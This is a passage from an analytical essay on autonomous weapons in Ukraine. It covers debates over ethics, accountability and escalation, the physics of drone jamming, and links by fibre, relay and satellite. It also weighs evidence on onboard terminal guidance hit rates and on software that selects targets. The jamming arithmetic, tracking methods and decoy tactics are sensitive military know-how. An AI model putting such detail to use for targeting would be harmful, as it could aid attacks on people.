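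David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace research centre, expects well-designed autonomous weapons in experienced hands to make the use of force more ethical. A ban would therefore defeat its own purpose, he argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Anyone who argues for a ban on grounds of dignity also has to explain why autonomous weapons are worse than artillery, which regularly kills people whom no gunner has seen or chosen. The landmine ban gives the dignity argument some support, because in 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off but left mines aimed at vehicles legal. However, the main concern then was that the banned mines kill indiscriminately, which a precise autonomous weapon might not do.

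#### Accountability

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that responsibility for errors and breaches of the rules is becoming harder to establish. They called machines targeting people a "moral red line" but, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), did not call for a blanket ban. Horowitz answers that the commander who authorized the weapon is responsible. The 2023 US directive takes a similar position, but Human Rights Watch objects that it leaves unclear who determines the "appropriate" level of human judgment. The directive also does not cover the CIA.

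Schneider pressed Horowitz on what legal duties are worth if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, and had nothing to do with autonomy. He is mostly right, since an unlawful order is unlawful whichever weapon carries it out. But a weapon loaded with an unlawful target profile can't refuse to attack, as a soldier could.

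#### Stability

Scharre fears what he calls a "flash war". Trading programs sometimes react to one another so fast that a stock market crashes within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when this happens, but he told 80,000 Hours that war has none. People can also follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and he is unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences as people do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons. These are good reasons to keep people in charge of escalation, but they do not justify a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. Horowitz is more worried that senior leaders will trust AI advice too much, which a ban on weapons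 would not address.

### Where the four views part

All four camps can live with an automatic gun that defends a warship against missiles while its crew watches. Their real disagreements are about these points:

- How often jamming cuts off the operator before anyone has chosen a target, and whether cables or better radios would solve the problem.
- How much of an attack software can handle reliably. The CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande expect programs that direct drones to select and engage targets without an operator soon, while Ramos rules this out for close combat.
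- Which attacks come too fast, or in numbers too large, for a person to consider each target properly.
- Whether permission to attack a class of targets, within a set time and area, amounts to a human decision to kill whoever the weapon then hits.
- Whether a missed attack is worse than a mistaken one, and how much it is worth to be able to call a weapon back. The directive states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", but Human Rights Watch thinks that never engaging may be right when a weapon targets people or lacks meaningful human control.
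- Whether an army that hands decisions to machines gains enough to force its rivals to do the same.

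## Whether jamming really separates operator and weapon

The necessity argument is right that jamming cuts many pilots off from their drones, most reliably when the drone is close to its target. But a machine does not always have to make a decision when the link is lost, because a person has often picked the target before takeoff. Engineers have also found several ways to keep the pilot connected, and at short range one of them is immune to jamming.

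### Why links fail near the target

A jammer acts on receivers, not transmitters. In *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"*, a July 2026 explainer from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, Maksym Teftul of the manufacturer TAF Industries points out that there are two receivers, one on the drone for the pilot's commands and one at the pilot's console for the video. Blocking either is enough to stop the attack. A receiver can recover a signal only if the signal is stronger than the background noise by some margin, so the jammer adds noise on the same frequency until the margin disappears.

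In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares jamming a drone's signal to interfering with a song. A jammer can drown out the song with a very large speaker or, if the listener is trying to follow Eminem, play another rapper at the same speed.

Much depends on distance. In open space, the power reaching a receiver falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. If both transmitters radiate equally in all directions, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is:

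jamming / signal = (jammer's power / pilot's power) × (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If the two transmitters are equally powerful and the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jamming arrives (10,000/500)² = 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands, a difference of 26 decibels. Halfway through the flight, the two signals were equally strong. The link therefore gets worse as the drone approaches whatever the jammer is protecting. The jammer is usually more powerful, too. Teftul gives 50 watts or more as typical, and against a one-watt control transmitter, 50 watts would raise the ratio to 20,000, or 43 decibels.

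The video link is less exposed to this jammer because the jammer is about as far from the pilot's console as the drone is. If both transmit at equal power, the jamming and the video reach the console at about the same strength. The jamming may still spoil the picture, but the pilot can sometimes watch video from a drone that no longer responds to commands.

Links also fail without jamming. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on an FPV team in the Donbas, with pilots up to 10 km from their targets. Drones began to lose contact as they descended among obstacles, and the team sometimes couldn't attack a target because it was behind a hill or a tall building. Pilots got around this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it in, but this was not accurate enough to hit a doorway or a window.

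At 10 km, the curvature of the Earth is a lesser problem. By the standard formula for the radio horizon, an antenna 5 metres above flat ground has a line of sight out to 15 km for a drone flying at 2 metres, and out to 50 km for one at 100 metres. Hills, trees and buildings block the path much sooner. At long range the horizon becomes decisive, because a drone 200 km away would have to fly above 2,000 metres to stay in view of that antenna, and air defences could easily detect it at that height.

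### One team's losses

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, recorded the outcomes of his team's drone sorties. In 43 percent, the drone hit the target and exploded as intended. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. Radio link problems therefore explain about two thirds of the failures, and the rest include dud warheads, flat batteries and pilots who missed.

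These figures come from a single team that flew cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios, and they may be biased in both directions. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly operating, which raised the losses. But the count excludes missions the team refused because of interference, weather or faults. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent.

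Jajcay writes that the vast majority of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. So a person had selected the target before takeoff, and jamming kept the pilot from steering the drone or aborting the attack. Terminal guidance alone would have solved the steering problem, so his figures are good evidence that links break but little evidence that weapons must choose their own targets.

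Jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. When Russian jammers were on, Russian drones couldn't fly in the area either, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes kept Jajcay's team from flying for hours. An army that depends on radio-controlled drones therefore can't jam everything all the time.

### More frequencies, then a cable

The simplest remedy is to transmit on frequencies that the jammer doesn't cover. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that FPV drones mostly used two frequency bands in 2023 but were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Many also switched to digital radios with frequency hopping, in which transmitter and receiver change frequency together in an agreed sequence. The jammer then has to spread its power over the whole range. If it covers forty times as much spectrum, its 400-fold advantage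 shrinks to tenfold, which is still enough to block a simple link. Directional antennas also help by concentrating power toward the drone. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations* (2025) lists them among the solutions Ukrainian firms have developed.

Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarizes the account of Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of Ukraine's 56th motorized brigade. When the brigade received its first jammers in September 2023, infantry commanders saw no use for them. They changed their minds in December, when Russian FPV drones began to attack relentlessly and eleven struck one position in a single day. In early 2024 the jammers worked well, and drivers reported seeing drones drop out of the air in front of their pickups.

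Then the Russians spread their radios across more frequencies. By spring, one module was no longer enough to protect a vehicle. By summer the brigade needed four or five, and by autumn seven. A pickup's generator couldn't supply seven 50-watt modules without extra batteries, and infantry could barely carry a kit with several. Any one radio could still be jammed, but a jammer that covered all the frequencies was too heavy and used too much power for the people who needed it.

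Shutyi dates the turning point to the end of 2024, when Russian drones controlled through fibre-optic cable began to arrive in large numbers. These drones send and receive commands and video through a cable that unwinds behind them, which the Atlantic Council describes as thinner than fishing line, so there is no radio link to jam. Shutyi writes that there was nothing to counter them during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region that winter. By spring, Russian FPV drones were reaching 10 km behind Ukrainian lines, up from 3 km a few months earlier. He now compares jammers to helmets, which may save a life but guarantee nothing.

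His conclusion applies to small drones near the front. He would also have noticed the drones that got through more than those that never arrived. Farther from the front, jamming still has an effect. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian drone routes before and after his unit set up a jammer, and the later routes avoided it.

The cable also carries a clear picture into basements and tunnels, where a radio drone would lose contact at once. It emits no signal that could reveal the drone or its pilot, as Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, noted in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). A pilot can land a fibre-optic drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass, so the drone can hide behind enemy lines for hours while a person still decides what it attacks.

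The range of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. Molloy gives 15 to 25 km as typical in January 2026 and reports later cases of 40 to 50 km, with Russia reportedly working toward 65 km. In November 2026, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) described wider Russian use of the cable on the Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft.

But the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. The cable also catches on trees. In the woods around Kursk, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Circling a target or doubling back can tangle the cable, and several pilots Jajcay met refused to use it.

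The price of fibre is now a serious problem too. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), a 50 km spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500 by the middle of the year, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. AI data centres compete for the same fibre. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reported in November that a Ukrainian manufacturer was facing a tenfold price increase and that Russia had secured 37 million miles of cable. At 20 km per drone, that would be enough for about three million drones.

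Ukrainian units have bought fibre-optic drones anyway. In mid-2026 the Kyiv Independent described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, but *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so both reports may be right. Its choice suggests that a jam-proof link is worth the extra money and weight for many front-line missions.

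### Relays and satellites

Where a cable can't reach, an army can shorten the radio path by putting a relay drone between the pilot and the attacking drone. In the earlier example, the jammer had a 400-fold advantage over a pilot 10 km away. A relay of the same power 1 km from the attacking drone would reduce that advantage to (1,000/500)² = 4. A high relay can also send signals over hills, and one at 3,000 metres has a line of sight of more than 200 km to a low antenna over flat country.

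In a mesh network, each radio can pass data to several others, so the connection can survive the loss of one. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia turned to mesh radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorized Starlink satellite terminals in February. The signal travels from ground stations near the front or along the Russian and Belarusian borders, then from drone to drone. In September 2026, Russian forces released video of a jet-powered drone flying into a Kyiv office building under remote control, despite jammers throughout the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, explained that a second drone was circling nearly 3 km above the building and relaying the signal.

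For an attack on the Crimean Bridge, Ukraine similarly used airborne relays, or "flying modems", to keep live video despite Russian jamming, according to Haslam (2026) in *Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack*.

Michael Bohnert of the research organization RAND told Moroziuk that the principle behind the radios is 15-year-old consumer technology and that the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving. The additional aircraft are the larger cost. The defender can also shoot them down or jam their receivers like any others.

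Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry SIM cards and connect through Ukrainian mobile operators. This connection is cheap, but it works only where there is coverage, and the defending government can restrict it. Russia has restricted mobile internet at home in response to Ukrainian drones, though the Kyiv Independent reported no apparent effect on the drones' ability to find targets.

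Satellites give the longest reach. Their links are hard to jam from the ground because the terminal's antenna points upward in a narrow beam and picks up little from transmitters on the ground. Without that protection, a nearby jammer would easily drown out the satellite, since distance alone gives a jammer 500 metres away a million-fold advantage over a satellite 500 km up. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is relatively cheap and "almost impossible to jam".

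The best example is the Hornet, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy. It costs around $5,000 and flies up to 200 km. In May 2026 a Ukrainian corps released video of Hornets hunting supply trucks up to 160 km behind the front. The trucks were moving and nobody had located them when the drones launched, yet pilots stay connected to the drones through Starlink. A Ukrainian drone analyst cited in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) explains that the signal can drop out in a steep dive, leaving target lock to finish the attack, but that the operator still makes the final choice of target.

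A satellite link is vulnerable because someone else may own it. Russia lost Starlink because of a company's decision. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that restrictions on American satellite services disrupted Ukraine's operations in October, which made its dependence on them obvious. A country without a secure network of its own has a stronger case for autonomy than the United States does, at least until an enemy starts attacking satellites.

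### Where the link cannot be kept

An army that can afford cable can usually keep a person connected to a drone at ranges of up to a few tens of kilometres, except in thick woods or when the drone has to circle. With satellites or a chain of relays, it can do so at several times that distance. Radio alone is much less dependable. Jajcay found that flying radio-controlled FPV drones became effectively impossible when enemy jammers were available and switched on.

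Deep strikes are a harder case. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that, according to Beskrestnov, two "domes" of jamming over Kyiv block drones guided by GPS or radio, while autonomous ones still hit the city. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the September strike, unless the domes were set up later or have gaps. His account still shows how jamming can favour weapons that need no link. But people select fixed targets such as refineries and power stations in advance, so these weapons need only better navigation to hit them.

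Under water, radio control is difficult even without jamming, because seawater absorbs the frequencies that drones use within a very short distance. Sound travels much further but slowly, so a message to a vehicle 10 km away and its reply would take about 13 seconds in total. An acoustic link also carries too little data for ordinary live video. A submerged weapon therefore needs a cable, regular trips to the surface or instructions that cover the whole mission.

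Keeping an operator connected to a weapon remains hard when the target is moving, was not found before launch and is beyond the reach of a fiber-optic cable, and when satellites are unavailable and relays have been jammed or shot down. A war over the western Pacific could produce many such cases. The war in Ukraine has produced fewer than the talk of constant jamming suggests, partly because Ukrainian forces have had Starlink for most of the war.

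### Whether autonomy is cheaper than a better link

A remedy for jamming that doubles the price of a drone lowers the cost of each hit only if jamming would otherwise destroy more than half the drones. Jajcay estimated that a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and his team lost about 37 percent of its sorties to radio trouble of all kinds. On average, the cable would not have paid for itself, even if it never snagged. With a $2,500 spool on a $350 drone, the threshold rises to 88 percent, though a radio drone would need a relay to fly as far as that spool reaches.

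But averages are misleading here. In a sector with active jammers, almost no radio drones get through, so a cable can be worth many times its price. That would explain why the National Guard buys so many of them despite the cost.

By the same calculation, a chip for onboard guidance would be worth up to 45 percent of the price of a sortie at Jajcay's rate of loss, or about $225 on his $500 sorties. This assumes that the chip saves every drone that enemy jamming would have destroyed, and that those drones then hit as often as the others. The chip costs the same at any distance, while fibre costs more with every kilometre and is normally used up in the attack. Onboard guidance is therefore probably cheaper than fibre at longer ranges, provided that the pilot has already locked on to the target.

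An army that lets software choose targets must also account for the testing the software needs and the mistaken attacks it makes. The army could reasonably prefer terminal guidance to cable, but prefer cable to letting the drone choose its targets.

We can't yet tell from published figures how often that last choice arises, because they seldom separate losses by cause. In a large Russian attack in mid-May 2026, Ukraine's air force counted 1,473 of 1,567 drones as "shot down or suppressed", a category that combines gunfire, interceptors and jamming. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays a RUSI estimate for Ukrainian attacks on well-defended sites, but that estimate also covers every kind of defence.

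Better records would list the cause of each drone's loss, its distance from the pilot, the type of link and whether a person had already selected a target. The most important figure is the share of drones that lost contact before anyone had selected a target, on missions where no cable, relay or satellite could have kept the pilot connected.

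## What onboard guidance has added to drone strikes in Ukraine

Terminal guidance addresses one version of the jamming problem, in which a pilot has already chosen a target and the link fails during the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian forces have used it in combat since at least 2024. It probably helps a lot when the pilot is inexperienced or a jammer is close to the target. But most published figures come from people who build, buy or promote the equipment, and the figures measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has picked.

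### From lock to impact

The TFL-1, made by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law, is a small camera and computer that fit on the front of an ordinary FPV drone. In a test that NPR watched, the pilot flew by hand until he had selected a moving car and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The TFL-1 takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 22 seconds at 80 km/h, which the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives as the drone's top speed.

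Kateryna Bondar saw an earlier version of the onboard guidance while researching her 2025 study for CSIS. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a truck. One program then tracked the truck, a second flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

This kind of tracking generally works by comparing images. At lock-on, the software stores the part of the image inside the square. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the most similar patch, moves the square there and updates the stored image, because the truck looks larger and different as the drone approaches. If the square drifts left of centre, the flight program turns the drone left. A basic tracker can do this without identifying the object. The Fourth Law also trained its network on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects, which should make the square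 less likely to slip onto a bush or a shadow.

Recognizing a target is difficult at long range because it is so small in the picture. A 6-metre truck at 500 metres spans about 0.7 degrees. On a camera that spreads 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, the truck is about five pixels wide, compared with 24 at 100 metres. This is consistent with a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in May 2025, cited by Stepanenko, that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 metres. Bondar had reported two months earlier that recognition worked at 1 km on average in combat, but her figure covers various aircraft, some with much better cameras. According to DroneXL (2026), by July 2026 a newer drone with the TFL-1 could lock on to targets up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 km/h.

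Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on at 500 metres no longer needs its pilot by the time it comes within that radius. Russia also has jammers with a much longer reach, and terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses contact with its pilot 5 km from the target. The VGI-9, a competing system, partly addresses this with a cruise control that the pilot can switch on if the link weakens. The drone then holds its altitude, speed and direction so that it may regain contact on the far side of the jamming.

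Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video from one guided attack. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that the drone loses its signal several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a message shows that it is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies on without further commands. The attack therefore still depended on the link until the pilot confirmed the target.

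Onboard steering is useful even without jamming. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between drone and pilot. A truck driving at 36 km/h covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot sees and steers toward where the truck was, not where it is. An onboard computer avoids the radio delay and can also finish a dive when a hill or building blocks the signal.

### Navigating by pictures of the ground

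Long-range drones face a different problem, finding their way without satellite navigation. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026), software analyses the terrain and landmarks below the drone and matches them with maps that the crew loaded before takeoff. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes software that compares roads, rivers and the contours of the landscape with detailed satellite images. A good match gives the drone's position. Between matches, the drone can estimate its movement from motion sensors or from how the scenery shifts in the camera, but the error grows until the next match.

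The method depends on the camera seeing distinctive features. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first use scenery to measure their movement only below 30 metres, because the ground didn't show enough detail from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, snow and darkness also hamper ordinary cameras, though the ministry says its systems can find their position by day and night.

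Ukraine's long-range drones need this kind of navigation to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border. Bondar writes that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. One such drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. A Lyutyi operator told her that he received a 15-to-20-page plan covering the mission minute by minute. When Bondar wrote, the Lyutyi's software flew parts of the route and a person mostly steered the final approach. The TFL-1 flies only the final approach, after a pilot has flown the route, but a person chose the target with both systems.

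### What a hit rate of 80 percent is worth

The most widely quoted numbers come from Bondar's interviews. She reports that onboard guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones can often do what previously took eight or nine. Several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on the success rates. This makes the rates more credible than one company's advertisement, but they are still estimates, not a count of flights. Bondar summarizes the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the cautious end of her ranges. The midpoints, 15 and 75 percent, give a fivefold increase.

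In Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, an official gave a higher baseline in 2024, saying that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He mainly blamed jamming for the misses. He predicted that drones with AI would reach about 80 percent, a figure that companies and journalists have repeated since.

How much an army gains from reaching an 80 percent hit rate depends on its earlier hit rate. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average.

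| Starting point | Hit rate before | Hit rate with guidance | Drones per hit before | Drones per hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pilots, Reuters | 10% | 80% (predicted) | 10 | 1.25 |
| Midpoints of the CSIS ranges | 15% | 75% | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Most units, Reuters (midpoint) | 40% | 80% (predicted) | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Onboard guidance would save a beginner almost nine drones per hit, but it would save a typical unit in the official's account just over one. Bondar herself puts the hit rate of highly skilled operators at 30 to 50 percent, so they can't normally have needed eight or nine drones per target.

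The same arithmetic limits what the manufacturer can truthfully claim. Azhnyuk has said the autonomy module raises the hit rate two to three times, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*, and two to four times, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. A pilot who already hits half the time can at most double that rate, and a fourfold gain is possible only for crews that were hitting at most a quarter of their targets.

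A much smaller gain can justify buying the module. Azhnyuk says it adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone. At that price, a unit that hits 40 percent of its targets would spend less per hit if its rate rose above 44 percent.

### Results from combat

Terminal guidance affects only the last part of the flight. The chance of a hit is the chance that the drone gets close enough for the pilot to lock on, multiplied by the chance that it hits after that. If 60 percent of drones get close enough and 80 percent of those hit, the overall hit rate is 48 percent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 80 percent rate even though fewer than half of the drones launched hit their targets.

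This may explain why TFL-1 modules did better in a trial than in combat. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays Le Monde's November 2025 reporting on two groups of users. In a front-line unit's trial, the first ten launches all hit, including some against targets where terrain blocked the radio signal, and the unit ordered 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade, fighting between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, bought 100, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

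Both samples are very small. If the true hit rate were 80 percent, ten hits in ten would still happen about once in nine tries, so the trial is compatible with the usual claim. The brigade's result is harder to reconcile with that claim, because at a true rate of 80 percent, ten or fewer hits in 20 would occur only about once in 400 tries. The crews were still learning, and they may have had harder targets or lost drones before lock-on. A 50 percent hit rate would still be a large improvement for a unit that had previously hit 15 percent of the time, but only a slight one for a unit that had hit 45 percent of the time.

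Jajcay's records from his FPV team, whose drones had no onboard guidance, allow a rough estimate of what such guidance could have achieved. Of every 100 sorties, 43 hit the target and exploded, about ten hit it with a dud warhead, and about 37 lost the drone to jamming or interference. Of the other 63 or so, which kept their link, about 53 reached the target. That is 84 percent, or 68 percent if only the 43 explosions count.

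If guidance had saved all 37 lost drones and they had then done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent, and perhaps somewhat further if the software also prevented pilots' misses. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore conceivable, but only if guidance saves nearly every drone that radio trouble would have brought down, including those that lost contact long before the pilot could lock on. The rate is easier to reach if duds count as hits.

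Guidance also does not fix other causes of failure. Jajcay writes that a quarter of his team's drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Few had night vision, although winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours, and none could fly in wind, rain, snow or fog.

### Why the numbers may mislead

Ukraine rewards its units with points they can spend on equipment. Scroll.media reported that in 2025 every confirmed target destroyed with a TFL-1 drone earned an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias. That is nearly half the price of The Fourth Law's own Lupynis drone, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists at 20,500 hryvnias, or $480. The bonus gives crews a reason to use guided drones where a hit is likely and easy to film, which would inflate the recorded success rate.

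But the statistics can also leave out real hits, since a drone that loses its video feed and then hits its target would count as a failure if strikes must be confirmed by video. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which makes similar software, told Reuters that crews can't always get that confirmation because the most valuable targets have jammers around them. His company was sure of only three destroyed tanks, along with many strikes on logistics targets.

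Hit rates depend as much on which missions crews choose as on how hits are counted. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex on a strike 20 km away against what appeared to be a Russian tank. He says there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the extra guidance. If crews use the software to attempt attacks they would once have refused, their hit rate might not rise at all, even though they destroy more targets. Jajcay's results also look much worse when declined missions are included.

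A hit may not destroy the target, either. Bondar's interviewees expected a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", close enough to hit a tank but not accurate enough to target the thin armour at the back of its turret. A skilled pilot with a working link can aim for that spot. The VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections after lock-on, but only while the link holds.

### What pilots reported

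A National Guard drone commander called Michael, who had tested onboard guidance a couple of times, found the results "quite inconclusive", according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarizes a Forbes report by David Hambling. He said that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer, and that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could reach the advertised 80 percent without AI. He did see a use for the technology against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

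In September 2025, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw, unfinished" and coped badly with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. The manufacturer in Stepanenko's study also called it raw. He said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that crews had trouble getting quadcopters close enough to use it. An engineer with the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that soldiers on foot were extremely difficult to recognize without advanced optics.

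These accounts are at least a year old, and earlier faults in similar systems did not last. In January 2024, combat footage showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reported a February 2024 analysis suggesting that Russia had turned off the Lancet's AI guidance. By March 2025, Hambling thought Russia had apparently solved the problems, and about a third of Lancet attacks used the lock-on function.

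A drone that loses contact before its pilot can lock on may still fail, so Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, probably overstated the case in 2026 when it argued that terminal guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. Its claim that guidance spread from short-range quadcopters in 2025 to fixed-wing drones in 2026 is more credible. One of those fixed-wing drones is the Hornet, which has a success rate above 80 percent according to a Russian Telegram channel cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel has no obvious motive to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but Hornet pilots usually keep a satellite link until the final dive, so the figure doesn't isolate what the onboard software contributes.

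### Decoys and painted trucks

Both armies deploy inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Bondar lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, yet she also credits AI with spotting decoys that fool people. Ukraine's defence ministry makes the same claim for its long-range drone software, which it says can tell real equipment from fakes by shape, surface texture and heat. The ministry gave no error rates with its claim, which is plausible when a thermal camera views a cold inflatable tank but less so when a cheap drone has a blurred daylight image.

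When a pilot picks the target, he has to recognize decoys. If he locks onto an inflatable tank, the drone will fly into it accurately, and someone may record the strike as a hit.

Russian crews have also started painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse software trained on ordinary shapes and camouflage. The stripes could fool a recognition program, but they might help simple tracking, which needs an object that contrasts with its surroundings.

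### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. In September 2025 Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media that the manufacturer Vyriy would fit the TFL-1 as standard to its Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front. Azhnyuk predicted at the time that most front-line drones would have such guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

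Two months after that date, the defence ministry reported that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision and that over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones. It said it wanted to equip all front-line drones this way but didn't say what share already were. The ministry's count of more than a million verified targets hit between January and July can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because it doesn't include the number of launches.

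Other signs point to rapid growth. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 in November 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that in April 2026 another drone that carries it gained the approval needed for large-scale purchases. The Lupynis costs about as much as similar drones without guidance, so price should no longer hold buyers back. The share is almost certainly far above 0.5 percent now, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it is a tenth or more than half.

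### From following a target to finding one

The evidence gives some confidence that once a pilot has picked a visible vehicle, cheap onboard software can often complete the attack after the drone loses its link. This weakens the case for letting weapons choose their own targets, because losing the link mid-attack was one of the situations in which jamming seemed to make that necessary.

Hit rates are almost no guide to how well software would choose targets. A hit rate is the share of attacks that reach the selected object, and it would be just as high if the pilot had selected the wrong one. In NPR's test, the drone followed a civilian car driven by a company employee exactly as it would have followed a Russian truck, and by the usual measure that was a success.

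To judge software that selects targets, an army would need to know how often it misses real targets and how often it marks something else by mistake. The Ukrainian ministry has reported that Avengers, a program that searches drone video on behalf of analysts, detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in the video and takes 2.2 seconds per item. It has not published the rate of false alarms, which matters more or less depending on who else is in the area.

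Suppose such a program also marked one civilian vehicle in 50 as military. On a road behind the front with 20 civilian vehicles for every military one, about 36 percent of the vehicles it marked would be civilian. Near the trenches, with ten military vehicles for every civilian one, the share would be below 1 percent. A good record at the front would therefore not guarantee that the same software would do well on the road.

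The distinction between following a target and finding one is already becoming less clear. Mex said that his drone's software recognizes cars and motorcycles and will adjust to a car if he places the marker imprecisely. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted a Ukrainian soldier who was delighted that the AI could detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot might not see it at all. A pilot who approves that square still authorizes the attack, but he relies on the program to identify the target.

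The ministry's accounts are also not entirely consistent. It insists that a human makes the final decision on every target. But it also says that on drones that attack up to 200 km behind the front, onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once the drone reaches a designated area, and automatically mark a target when they recognize a valid one. Whether these drones are autonomous weapons depends on whether they wait for an operator's approval before diving.

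Ukrainian officials and engineers mostly say that drones selecting targets independently is still to come. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes the current capability as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, locking and terminal guidance. In June, dev.ua (2026) reported that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had described cheap drones that search for and destroy targets as the next step.

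Russia may already have let a drone choose its own target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen the target itself. Even if it did, the wreckage can't show whether the people who launched it intended it to hit a petrol station.

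## Whether missile and drone attacks come too fast for human approval

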